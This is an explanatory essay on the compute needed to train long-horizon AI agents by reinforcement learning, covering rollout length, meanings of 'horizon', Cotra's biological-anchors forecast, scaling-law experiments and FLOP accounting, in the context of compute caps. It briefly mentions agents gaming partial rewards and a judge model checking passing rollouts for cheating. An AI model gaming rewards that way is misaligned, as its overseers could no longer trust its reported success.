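# Rollout length and the compute cost of training long-horizon AI agents

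## What has to be estimated, and the terms needed

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Its length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and writes during the attempt. A rollout on a quick question might be a few hundred tokens long. On a job that would take a programmer a day, it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the score often comes only at the end.

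Some people draw the policy-relevant conclusion that training agents for long autonomous work will always take a lot of computation, however good the training environments become. They reason that an agent has to produce a very long rollout before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

The argument matters most to people who propose a compute cap, meaning a legal or treaty limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. Such a cap does not limit the stock of training environments, the software in which agents practise and are scored, or the data recorded from agents already at work. A developer under a cap can go on collecting both for years. The cap restrains autonomy only if learning from them continues to require a lot of compute; otherwise, the developer's agents will grow more autonomous while it complies with the cap.

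*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post from AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that a developer can give a model a billion next-token predictions to practise on but not a billion video games, partly because nobody has made that many and partly because, at ten hours each, they would take ten billion hours to play. The first obstacle is a shortage of environments, which developers can fix with money and effort without exceeding any cap. The second looks more like a compute requirement, but converting hours of play into computation requires estimates of how many tokens the model processes per hour and how much compute each token takes. The model also might not need a billion games.

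### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Pretraining comes first. It trains the model to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. The training signal is dense because every prediction is checked against the token that follows.

Suppose the pretrained model is now used as an agent to repair a software library that reads dates out of text and crashes on 29 February. The prompt holds the bug report and some instructions. The model writes a command to list the files. The environment, a sealed-off copy of the library with a command line, runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. The model opens a file, edits a function, runs some tests, reads an error and edits again. After perhaps thirty steps, it reports that the job is done. A verifier, a program the developer wrote beforehand, then runs tests the model hasn't seen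 and returns the outcome reward, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in a guide to training agents this way, recommends starting with this kind of pass-or-fail score.

A single score of 1 is hard to interpret, since the task may just have been easy. Group-relative training therefore runs the same task several times and compares the results. The best-known algorithm of this type is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose the model attempts the date bug eight times and passes twice. The group's average score is 0.25, so each passing rollout is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes their size but not their sign. The weight update then makes the tokens the model wrote in the two passing rollouts somewhat more probable, and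 the tokens it wrote in the other six somewhat less.

This is a crude way to assign credit. It reinforces a pointless detour in a passing rollout along with the repair, and it discourages a good first move in a failing rollout. These errors average out only over many rollouts. A pass-or-fail score also provides at most one bit of information for a whole 100,000-token rollout, whereas a document of the same length gives a model in pretraining about 100,000 predictions to learn from.

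If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, though the developer has paid for all eight. This is one reason for NVIDIA's advice that reinforcement learning works best when the model already gets the behaviour right some of the time. The developer also can't generate one big batch of rollouts and train on it forever, because the method relies on attempts from the current model, and each update changes the model.

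Training on recorded data doesn't require rollouts from the new model. If transcripts of agents doing a job well already exist, a developer can train the model to predict them token by token, much as in pretraining. NVIDIA says its software can collect scored attempts from a "teacher" agent and turn them into demonstrations for this purpose. The original rollouts still took compute, but another company may have run them years earlier. Whether those FLOP count against the new model's cap depends on how the cap defines training.

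### Four meanings of "horizon"

People use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities, and switching between them makes the cost argument look stronger than it is. Debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem shows how much these quantities can differ. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, treats this sort of job as typical of a long task. The example assumes that the job takes a skilled human eight hours. The other figures below are also assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

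The *task horizon* is the human's time, eight hours or 28,800 seconds. It describes the task and involves no model at all.

The *rollout length* is the number of tokens in the model's attempt, say 200,000 over 150 steps. The eight hours a person needs for the task don't determine this number. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

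The *credit horizon* is the number of later steps over which the learning algorithm attributes reward to an earlier action. With only an outcome reward, the agent's first command shares credit for a result 149 steps later. If the developer scores each step separately, the credit horizon can shrink to almost nothing, even though the task and the rollout are no shorter. NVIDIA's guide gives an example of partial scores for a coding agent, with 0.1 for choosing the right tool and 0.3 for passing part of a test, but warns that too many partial scores can teach the model to earn them instead of doing the task.

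The *effective horizon length* comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, where it multiplies the cost of training. It is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process on average before one can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Suppose a change raises the success rate on the debugging job from 50% to 55%. To see a difference of that size at two standard errors takes about 800 rollouts with the change and 800 without. If each rollout counts as eight subjective hours, that makes 46 million subjective seconds, or nearly a year and a half. (Real training doesn't test changes one at a time. Each update draws on the same rollouts to adjust all the weights together, so this figure illustrates the unit and isn't a training bill.)

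| Term | What it measures | The eight-hour debugging job |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | A skilled human's time | 28,800 seconds |
| Rollout length | Tokens the model writes and reads | 200,000 tokens |
| Credit horizon | Later steps that affect an action's reward | Up to 149 steps with an outcome reward, close to none with a score for every step |
| Effective horizon length | Data needed to tell whether a change helped | About 46 million subjective seconds |

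A single step of this job is about 1,300 tokens, and the effective horizon length is 320 million tokens, roughly 240,000 times as long. Cotra's effective horizon length directly affects the compute needed for learning, and it depends on more than the length of the task. In the passage AI Futures Project quotes, she also lists sparse or noisy reward signals, chance in the consequences of actions, and rare but very important situations. A short task with a noisy reward signal could have a longer effective horizon than a long task with a clean one.

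### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure also uses the word "horizon", for a property of a model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the task horizon at which a model succeeds half the time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. One of the paper's main authors, in a later note for METR, describes the result as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not a measure of how long an agent can run unattended, though it is easily mistaken for one.

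METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR (2026) explained in March that a correction to its statistical model had by itself lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

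The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade, and according to the note by the paper's author, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Using data that Google and OpenAI released about their own internal use, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Those figures aren't directly comparable with a 50% horizon, and they are based on how long tasks take people who know their projects well, whereas METR times people who are new to the task. Still, anyone who wants a cap to restrain "autonomy" has to decide whether that means autonomy on benchmark tasks or in everyday work.

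### The estimate as a product

The compute for a stretch of reinforcement learning is roughly

C = F × L × G × N × E

where F is the FLOP per token, L the rollout length, G the number of rollouts in each group, N the number of different tasks, and E the number of times training returns to each task. The last three multiply to the total number of rollouts. NVIDIA reports about 1.2 million of them for its Nemotron 3 Super model, across 37 datasets.

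If all 1.2 million rollouts were as long as the debugging job, at 200,000 tokens each, the run would total 2.4 × 10^11 tokens. A common rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and another 6 to train on it. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion of them, F is about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the whole run takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

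Any of the factors might grow with the task horizon. Rollout length almost certainly grows, though perhaps less than proportionally if agents keep finding shorter routes than people do. FLOP per token can gradually rise, because the model does more computation for each token when the preceding text is longer. Group size is a bigger concern. If a job has ten stages and the model has a 60% chance of completing each, it completes the whole job about 0.6% of the time, and fewer than one in twenty groups of eight attempts contain even one success. The developer then needs bigger groups, or many more of them, for the model to learn anything.

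Longer tasks could require either more or fewer training tasks and repeats. AI Futures Project suggests that people handle long projects with a modest set of general skills, such as planning, memory and breaking a goal into stages. It suggests that an AI with these skills may find the step from a one-year task to a far longer one easier than the step from a second to a day, in which case long tasks would need few rollouts of their own. But on shorter tasks, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. His data can't show what happens at a year, but they make it risky to assume that every doubling of task length takes the same amount of training.

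Two exponents can summarize all this. Let h be the task horizon, and suppose that rollout length grows as h^a and the total number of rollouts as h^b, with compute per token constant. Total compute then grows as h^(a+b). Suppose tasks go from one hour to a hundred hours and rollout length grows in proportion (a = 1). If the number of rollouts stays the same (b = 0), compute rises by a factor of 100. If the number of rollouts also rises by a factor of 100 (b = 1), compute rises by a factor of 10,000. If the number of rollouts instead falls by a factor of 100 (b = −1), because the model is already competent when it starts the long tasks, compute doesn't rise at all. The intuition about ten-hour video games concerns a, while most of the disagreement is over b.

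### What would make the claim true or false

The claim holds only if models need practice on full-length tasks and the number of full-length rollouts does not fall fast enough to offset their length. It fails if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, if developers can score the parts of a long task reliably enough to train on them separately, or if recordings of other agents supply most of what a model needs. Training on the parts separately is harder for tasks that are long by METR's definition, which excludes any task that can be trivially split into independent pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

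Some obstacles to long autonomy have little to do with compute. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A model uses almost no FLOP while it waits six months for a result. If agents lag on such work because they lack good environments and fast feedback, rather than compute, better environments could let them catch up even under a compute cap.

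The total compute that training requires matters as well as how fast it grows. If the requirement rises a hundredfold, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, it would stop a developer limited to 10^23 FLOP but not one limited to 10^25.

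## Horizon length in the biological-anchors forecasts, and tests of it

Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the best-known attempt to put a FLOP figure on training of this kind. Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020, where TAI means roughly a model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. Nobody had trained anything like it, so she used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. She put most weight on a family of estimates in which the model does about as much computation per second as a human brain and learns the way ordinary neural networks do. Her medians within this family run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, and most of the spread comes from an input called the effective horizon length.

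### From a brain-sized model to a compute bill

Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person gets through in a second, however fast the hardware runs. P is the number of parameters, or weights. K × P^α is the number of samples the model has to learn from, and H is the effective horizon length, measured in subjective seconds per sample. A sample can be as short as one token for next-word prediction, but it might take years for a skill whose results show only over a career.

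Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and multiplied this by ten to allow for the state of 2020's architectures, so F is 10^16. To get P, she assumed that a model spends 1 to 100 FLOP on each parameter in a forward pass (one run of the network, which for a language model handles one token) and makes 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. Her central value for α is about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many samples.

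Cotra also worked through a smaller case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need a few hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training would then take 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10, samples. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per sample and 10^11 FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her report prints 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but only 3 × 10^9 gives her total.) At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training would cost about $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it. If each sample took one second instead of an hour, the same model would cost about $65,000.

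For the brain-sized model, Cotra split the values of the horizon length, H, into three ranges. She combined probability distributions, so her medians are not the products of the middle values.

| Range of H | Subjective time per sample | Middle of the range | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
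| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

(Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but only the 1.7 weeks shown here fits a middle value of one year.) AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program and one of the largest training runs of the time, took about 10^23 FLOP, so even the short range required a hundred million times as much compute.

In the formula, compute is proportional to H. If H also grew in proportion to the task horizon, a task a hundred times as long would take a hundred times the compute. This is the case a + b = 1, where a and b are the exponents introduced earlier. But proportional growth in H is an assumption about the task and the training method, and Cotra did not take it for granted.

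### Why each sample might take years, or minutes

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a horizon of years starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota 2 system on 7,000 subjective years of Dota 2, while human players reach professional level in a few years. A model that transformed the economy would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as fast as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that efficient by hand. Training would instead have to produce a model that is itself a fast learner, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models is the better learner might take about as long.

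In one version of such training that she described, the model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and then a person grades the result. The developer would have to run thousands of forward passes per second to fit those years into a few hours of clock time.

She also listed reasons why H could be much shorter. Human ratings can stand in for distant consequences, and some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones. An agent might also act only at the start of a long episode, while the rest plays out in an environment that takes less compute to run than the model. The reason most useful for estimating compute is that what an agent has to learn over a long horizon can be very simple. She imagined an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward while walking right doesn't.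 Learning to move the body takes a great many short samples, but learning to go left might take only a few long ones. With N one-step samples and M 10,000-step samples, the average horizon is (N + 10,000M)/(N + M). If N is a million, the average is about 1.1 steps when M is 10 and about 100 steps when M is 10,000.

OpenAI's Dota 2 system reached strong play with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It beat people because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre whole-game strategy. The result is therefore mixed evidence on whether training with short horizons is enough for long autonomous tasks.

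Cotra's genome anchor shows how much the number of long samples matters. It keeps the brain-sized F and makes each sample last one to 32 years, but it replaces 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution only had to search over genomes. The median drops from 10^38 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP even though the samples are no shorter. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor, partly because the same reasoning implies that the fast video-game learner would cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had built one.

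Most training mixes short and long samples, and their average length can depend heavily on the rare long ones. AI Futures Project guessed that AI training is perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If these are shares of samples, and the samples take one second, ten minutes and eight hours respectively, the average is about 340 seconds, 288 of which come from the last 1%.

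Cotra described a version of this in which a fraction q of the samples goes to one-second behaviours, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second behaviours, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. These figures match a calculation in which the 32-year behaviours get all the samples that are left. When q is 0.8, that is about one sample in two million, but it still contributes more than half of the average.

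She at first thought that long-horizon samples would dominate the cost. By the end she was unsure whether they would, or whether a model would learn nearly everything it needed from predicting what comes next. She noted that the people she had talked to disagreed about timelines largely because their intuitions differed on this question.

### Does the horizon belong to the task or to the training mix?

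The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in comments on the draft about what H describes. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon. He took H to be the average number of subjective seconds per sample across a model's training run. On this reading, a developer can train a model on many day-long tasks and the average horizon can still be short, because text prediction supplies so many more samples.

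Shah thought it was a mistake to speak of GPT-3's horizon, because H is a property of the task. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, so none of its tasks had a horizon longer than that, and its 300 billion training tokens amounted to around 100 million examples of that length. He was therefore not surprised that it did well on tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens. He also argued that H is the only term in the formula that can distinguish an easy job from a hard one. For example, developers might build both a document summariser and a personal assistant from the same pretrained model, and one would expect the assistant to take longer to develop.

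Kokotajlo and Shah ended up closer to agreement than they began. Shah granted that Cotra's definition fits Kokotajlo's reading, and thought this was because she assumed a developer would train the model for a single task. Both accepted that a developer might do nearly all the training on text and then fine-tune the model on long tasks with negligible compute. Kokotajlo gave 50% to the short range, 20% to the medium and 10% to the long; Shah gave 30%, 40% and 10%. When Shah put all his weight on the short range, his median date for transformative AI became only about ten years earlier, 2041.

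An estimate of training compute has to draw on both definitions of H. The total depends on the whole mix of samples, as Kokotajlo said, but the number of long samples in the mix depends on what the task demands. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10^13 tokens and then generates the 1.2 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens from the earlier example. Those rollouts add 2.4% to the token count. If the task needs 1.2 billion rollouts instead, they contain 24 times as many tokens as pretraining. The dispute is over whether fine-tuning compute is negligible, and neither definition of H settles it.

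### How the horizon anchors look in 2026

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast this year in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra's central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late, mostly because she had underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the estimate from later data was about 200%.

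Alexander judged that all three horizon ranges had missed by at least a factor of ten. He ruled out seconds because METR's measurements show that models already do most tasks of that length, and longer ones, without being generally intelligent. He doubted that years would be necessary because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. He pointed out that if the average employee of an AI lab stays for less than a year, a series of people with horizons under a year can evidently do valuable work. But he didn't think the errors had mattered much, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled, and keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would have left the forecast almost unchanged.

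The argument against an H of seconds depends on equating H with the task horizon, which METR measures. Cotra's short range implies that a model could become transformative after about 10^31 FLOP of training on short samples. No developer has reported a run close to that size, so today's models falling short of general intelligence doesn't refute that range. If anything, models trained mainly on text can now complete tasks of several hours, which suggests that H can be much shorter than the task horizon.

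His other point, that the choice of horizon hardly matters, depends on what the forecast is for. Moving from one of Cotra's ranges to the next multiplies the compute by roughly a thousand or more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithmic gains, grows 10.7 times a year, and at that rate developers gain a factor of a thousand in about three years. Under a fixed compute cap, only the algorithms can improve, and at threefold a year the same gain takes more than six years, or longer if the cap slows research. An error in the horizon that barely shifts a date forecast could therefore determine whether a cap works for most of a decade.

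### Changing only the credit horizon

In Cotra's formula, doubling the horizon doubles the data needed. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested a version of that claim at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, using a setting simple enough that they could vary the horizon alone.

Their environment uses MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The next digit does not depend on the agent's answer. The task has no episodes, and every rollout has 512 steps. Only the credit horizon, h, gets longer.

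The experimenters controlled h through the discount rate γ. When the algorithm credits an action for later rewards, it weights a reward t steps later by γ^t. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and tried values of h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero, and the algorithm credits each answer only with its own reward, which is correct for this task. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and the algorithm also credits the answer with hundreds of rewards for digits that the agent hasn't seen yet. It then needs more data to learn that the answer didn't affect those rewards.

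Hilton and colleagues derived how much this should hurt. A training algorithm estimates from a batch of experience which way to adjust the weights, and this estimate, the gradient, is noisy. For a basic policy-gradient algorithm in such an environment, the covariance of the gradient, a measure of the noise, is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ and Π are matrices that don't depend on h. Σ is noise inherent in the task. Π is noise from giving credit to the wrong actions, and its multiplier is zero at h = 1, about 8 at h = 10 and 98 at h = 100.

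The multiplier h + 1/h − 2 comes from adding up the irrelevant rewards. These rewards are independent, so their variances add, each weighted by the square of its discount. The weights sum to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + ... = γ²/(1 − γ²). Substituting γ = (h − 1)/(h + 1) gives (h − 1)²/(4h), which equals (h + 1/h − 2)/4, and the factor of 1/4 is absorbed into Π. Once h is more than a few steps, the noise is close to an affine function of h, meaning a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin.

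If the variance of the gradient doubles, doubling the batch size brings it back to its original level, so the data needed grows in proportion to the variance. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be an affine function of the credit horizon h, with one part that is constant and another that is proportional to h.

To check this, they trained networks with 1/64 to 8 times a default parameter count for 2^25 (about 34 million) steps each, and counted how many steps each network took to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed straight lines with an intercept, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as h rose, which they suspected was a problem with their training settings.

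The intercept can greatly change a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 1,000,000 + 10,000h steps, so the intercept is 100 times the slope. Someone who has seen only h = 1 and assumes data grows in proportion to the horizon will get the following.

| Credit horizon h | Steps actually needed | Steps forecast by proportion from h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
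| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |

Raising h from 1 to 100 only doubles the data. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the data by about 50, and beyond that the growth is nearly proportional. So a developer who needs little extra data for the first hundredfold increase shouldn't expect the same of the next. But a forecast that assumes proportional growth from the start stays about 100 times too high, however long the horizon gets. Cotra's calculation could overestimate in this way because it takes a data requirement from existing neural networks and multiplies all of it by H.

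Nobody knows how large the intercept is for tasks that matter. Hilton and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the intercept is negligible for any realistic tasks. A large intercept seems plausible for a language-model agent, since most of the skills it needs to repair a software library (reading code, writing it, using a command line) have little to do with how long the job lasts. But if the model has already learned those skills in pretraining, the intercept for the remaining reinforcement learning could be small, and the compute required would then grow in proportion to horizon length even at short horizons.

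### Other games, and what the digits leave out

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on Dota 2, with one player on each side, and on three simple video games from a collection called Procgen. Scores in games often improve in fits and starts, which makes it hard to see any regularity. They therefore measured an agent's performance by the least compute that would train any model of the same type to the same score. Measured this way, performance followed a smooth law in the number of parameters N and the number of steps E:

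I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is performance and the other symbols are constants fitted for each environment. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it gets more practice, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance model size against practice. The best model size rises as a power of the compute budget, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8, and the exponent for language models falls in the same range.

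This gives some support to Cotra's use of one formula for very different kinds of learning. Her idea that the multiplier varies enormously between tasks also holds up. To make the best use of compute, a model of a given size has to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on the digits with h = 1. The paper suggests horizon length, in a broad sense, as one explanation. It is more cautious about the exact exponents, because the learning rate wasn't tuned separately for each budget and some of the larger models hadn't trained for long enough.

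The law for h itself comes only from the digits, and a long agent task differs from those in several ways. Each digit is independent of the one before, whereas an agent's first edit to a file changes everything it sees afterwards. The digits also require no exploration. Even a random guess is right one time in ten, so the model never faces a long stretch in which every attempt scores zero. And a long credit horizon is pure waste on this task, since the developer could set h to 1 and lose nothing. A developer who scores a software repair only when it is finished can't do that, because the agent would then learn almost nothing about its early steps. (A single score at the end brings noise of its own, which the formula for the digits doesn't cover.)

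Real long tasks probably need more data than the affine law predicts, because the law leaves out exploration and delayed rewards. Prior knowledge should reduce the data needed. From the law they fitted to Dota 2, the authors estimated that even an infinitely large version of their network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a person. But their networks started from scratch, and the authors expected the gap to be smaller for models that had already learned something useful.

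### Longer episodes without more of them

Learning theorists have asked more generally whether an agent needs more episodes when episodes get longer. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed this as an open problem in 2018. To compare episodes of different lengths fairly, theorists usually cap the total reward for each episode at 1, because longer episodes could otherwise offer more reward. A pass-or-fail outcome reward satisfies this condition automatically.

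The researchers who took up the problem credited Jiang and Agarwal with the conjecture that the number of episodes must grow as some power of the horizon. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved otherwise. For problems with a limited number of distinct situations, they gave a method whose episode count grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, although the method takes far too much computation to run in practice. Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient algorithm with a similar guarantee. A bandit is a problem that ends after one action, so the title asks whether a long problem is any harder than the shortest possible one. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's total shortfall from the best possible reward, over K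 episodes, is at most

√(SAK) + S²A

where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions available in each. The length of the episode appears only in the logarithms. An intuitive reason is that the same rules apply at every step, so a longer episode also gives the agent more chances to learn them.

In a small problem with 10 situations and 10 actions, getting the average shortfall down to 1% of the maximum reward takes on the order of a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether an episode has 10 steps or 1,000. But the longer episodes raise the total from 10 million steps to a billion, and since the agent has to compute at every step, compute also rises a hundredfold. "No harder" in this literature means that no more episodes are needed, so b = 0 in the earlier notation, while the exponent a for the length of each rollout is still 1.

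The guarantee also weakens quickly as S grows, because the algorithm has to visit situations repeatedly to learn about them. For a language-model agent, the situation is everything it has read and written so far, so it will almost never meet the same one twice. This makes S so large that the bound puts no useful limit on the number of rollouts. Although the theorems show that length alone doesn't increase the number of episodes needed, they don't establish that an agent can learn to do a week's software work in as few rollouts as an hour's.

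## Counting the compute in one long rollout

The number of FLOP in one rollout is much easier to work out than the number of rollouts a model needs. The FLOP count depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens and, in very long rollouts, how the model attends to earlier tokens.

### Eight FLOP per active parameter

The rule of thumb used earlier, 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, comes from counting operations. For each token, a forward pass uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the rollout, the training program runs the text through the model again and then does a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, calculates that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, because the program needs gradients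 for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. Training on each token therefore takes 6 FLOP per active parameter, and generating it brings the total to 8.

Tokens the model reads usually take about as much compute as tokens it writes. Training doesn't teach the model to reproduce a test suite's output, for example, but the network still has to process that output because what the model wrote next depended on it. Some newer designs use less compute for reading. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one that uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads. If the model reads four-fifths of the tokens in a rollout, the average is 9.6 billion parameters per token, so generating the rollout takes 40% less compute than it would at 16 billion throughout.

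Other choices raise the total. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the total from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter. Some methods also train a critic, a second model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes the critic and the reward model in its accounting. Group-relative training needs no critic, but developers may still use other models as judges. The AI company Reflection did this when training its agent model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A judge checked for cheating in software and terminal rollouts that had passed their tests. It received only the final patch,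 so it probably added little compute.

### Where attention overtakes the parameters

The figure of 8 leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the cost of a forward pass, in FLOP per token, as

2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

where N is the number of parameters, n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the number of tokens in the context, and d_model the model's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent a token. The second term is attention. In each layer, the model takes about 2 × d_model FLOP to compare a token with one earlier token and as many again to draw information from it. The average token has half the text before it, which turns the 4 into a 2.

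In the standard design, N is about 12 × n_layer × d_model². The two terms are equal when

24 × n_layer × d_model² = 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

or n_ctx = 12 × d_model. Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, far below this point, so they dropped the attention term and used 6N for training. Anyone who applies their rule to a million-token rollout drops it too.

A model with 83 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 100 billion parameters, and attention takes more compute than the parameters do once a rollout passes 120,000 tokens. (The Megatron formula puts this crossover at half that length because it also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't need.) Learning triples both amounts of compute, so the crossover doesn't move. Beyond it, total compute grows much faster than length. For this model, a rollout of a million tokens takes about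 51 times as much compute as one of 100,000. If no other factors mattered, long rollouts would take considerably more compute than the simple count suggests.

A model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to run the whole preceding text through its weights again for each new token. Without the cache, writing a million tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^17, even with attention left out. But each new token still has to attend to the cached ones, so caching doesn't remove the compute needed for attention. The cache also takes up memory, and *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, notes that a single long request can grow to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs short, the system may have to interrupt a rollout and later process its context again, which takes compute that the simple count leaves out.

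Sparse attention reduces the attention term. For each new token, the model attends only to a small selected part of the earlier text, often taken from a compressed version. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that at a million tokens of context, its V4-Pro model needs 27% of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, despite having more active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the compute needed to generate a token by only a quarter. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. These are the developer's own figures. The compute figures count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, so a regulator who counted every operation equally would get different numbers.

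Context compaction shortens the text instead. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents by cutting each long rollout into chunks. At each boundary they kept the question, the plan from the first step and the last few turns of reasoning, and discarded the raw tool responses. They report nearly the same results as training on full sequences of 128,000 tokens, at about twice the speed. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to diagnose the gaps and reread the material.

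### How long rollouts are in 2026

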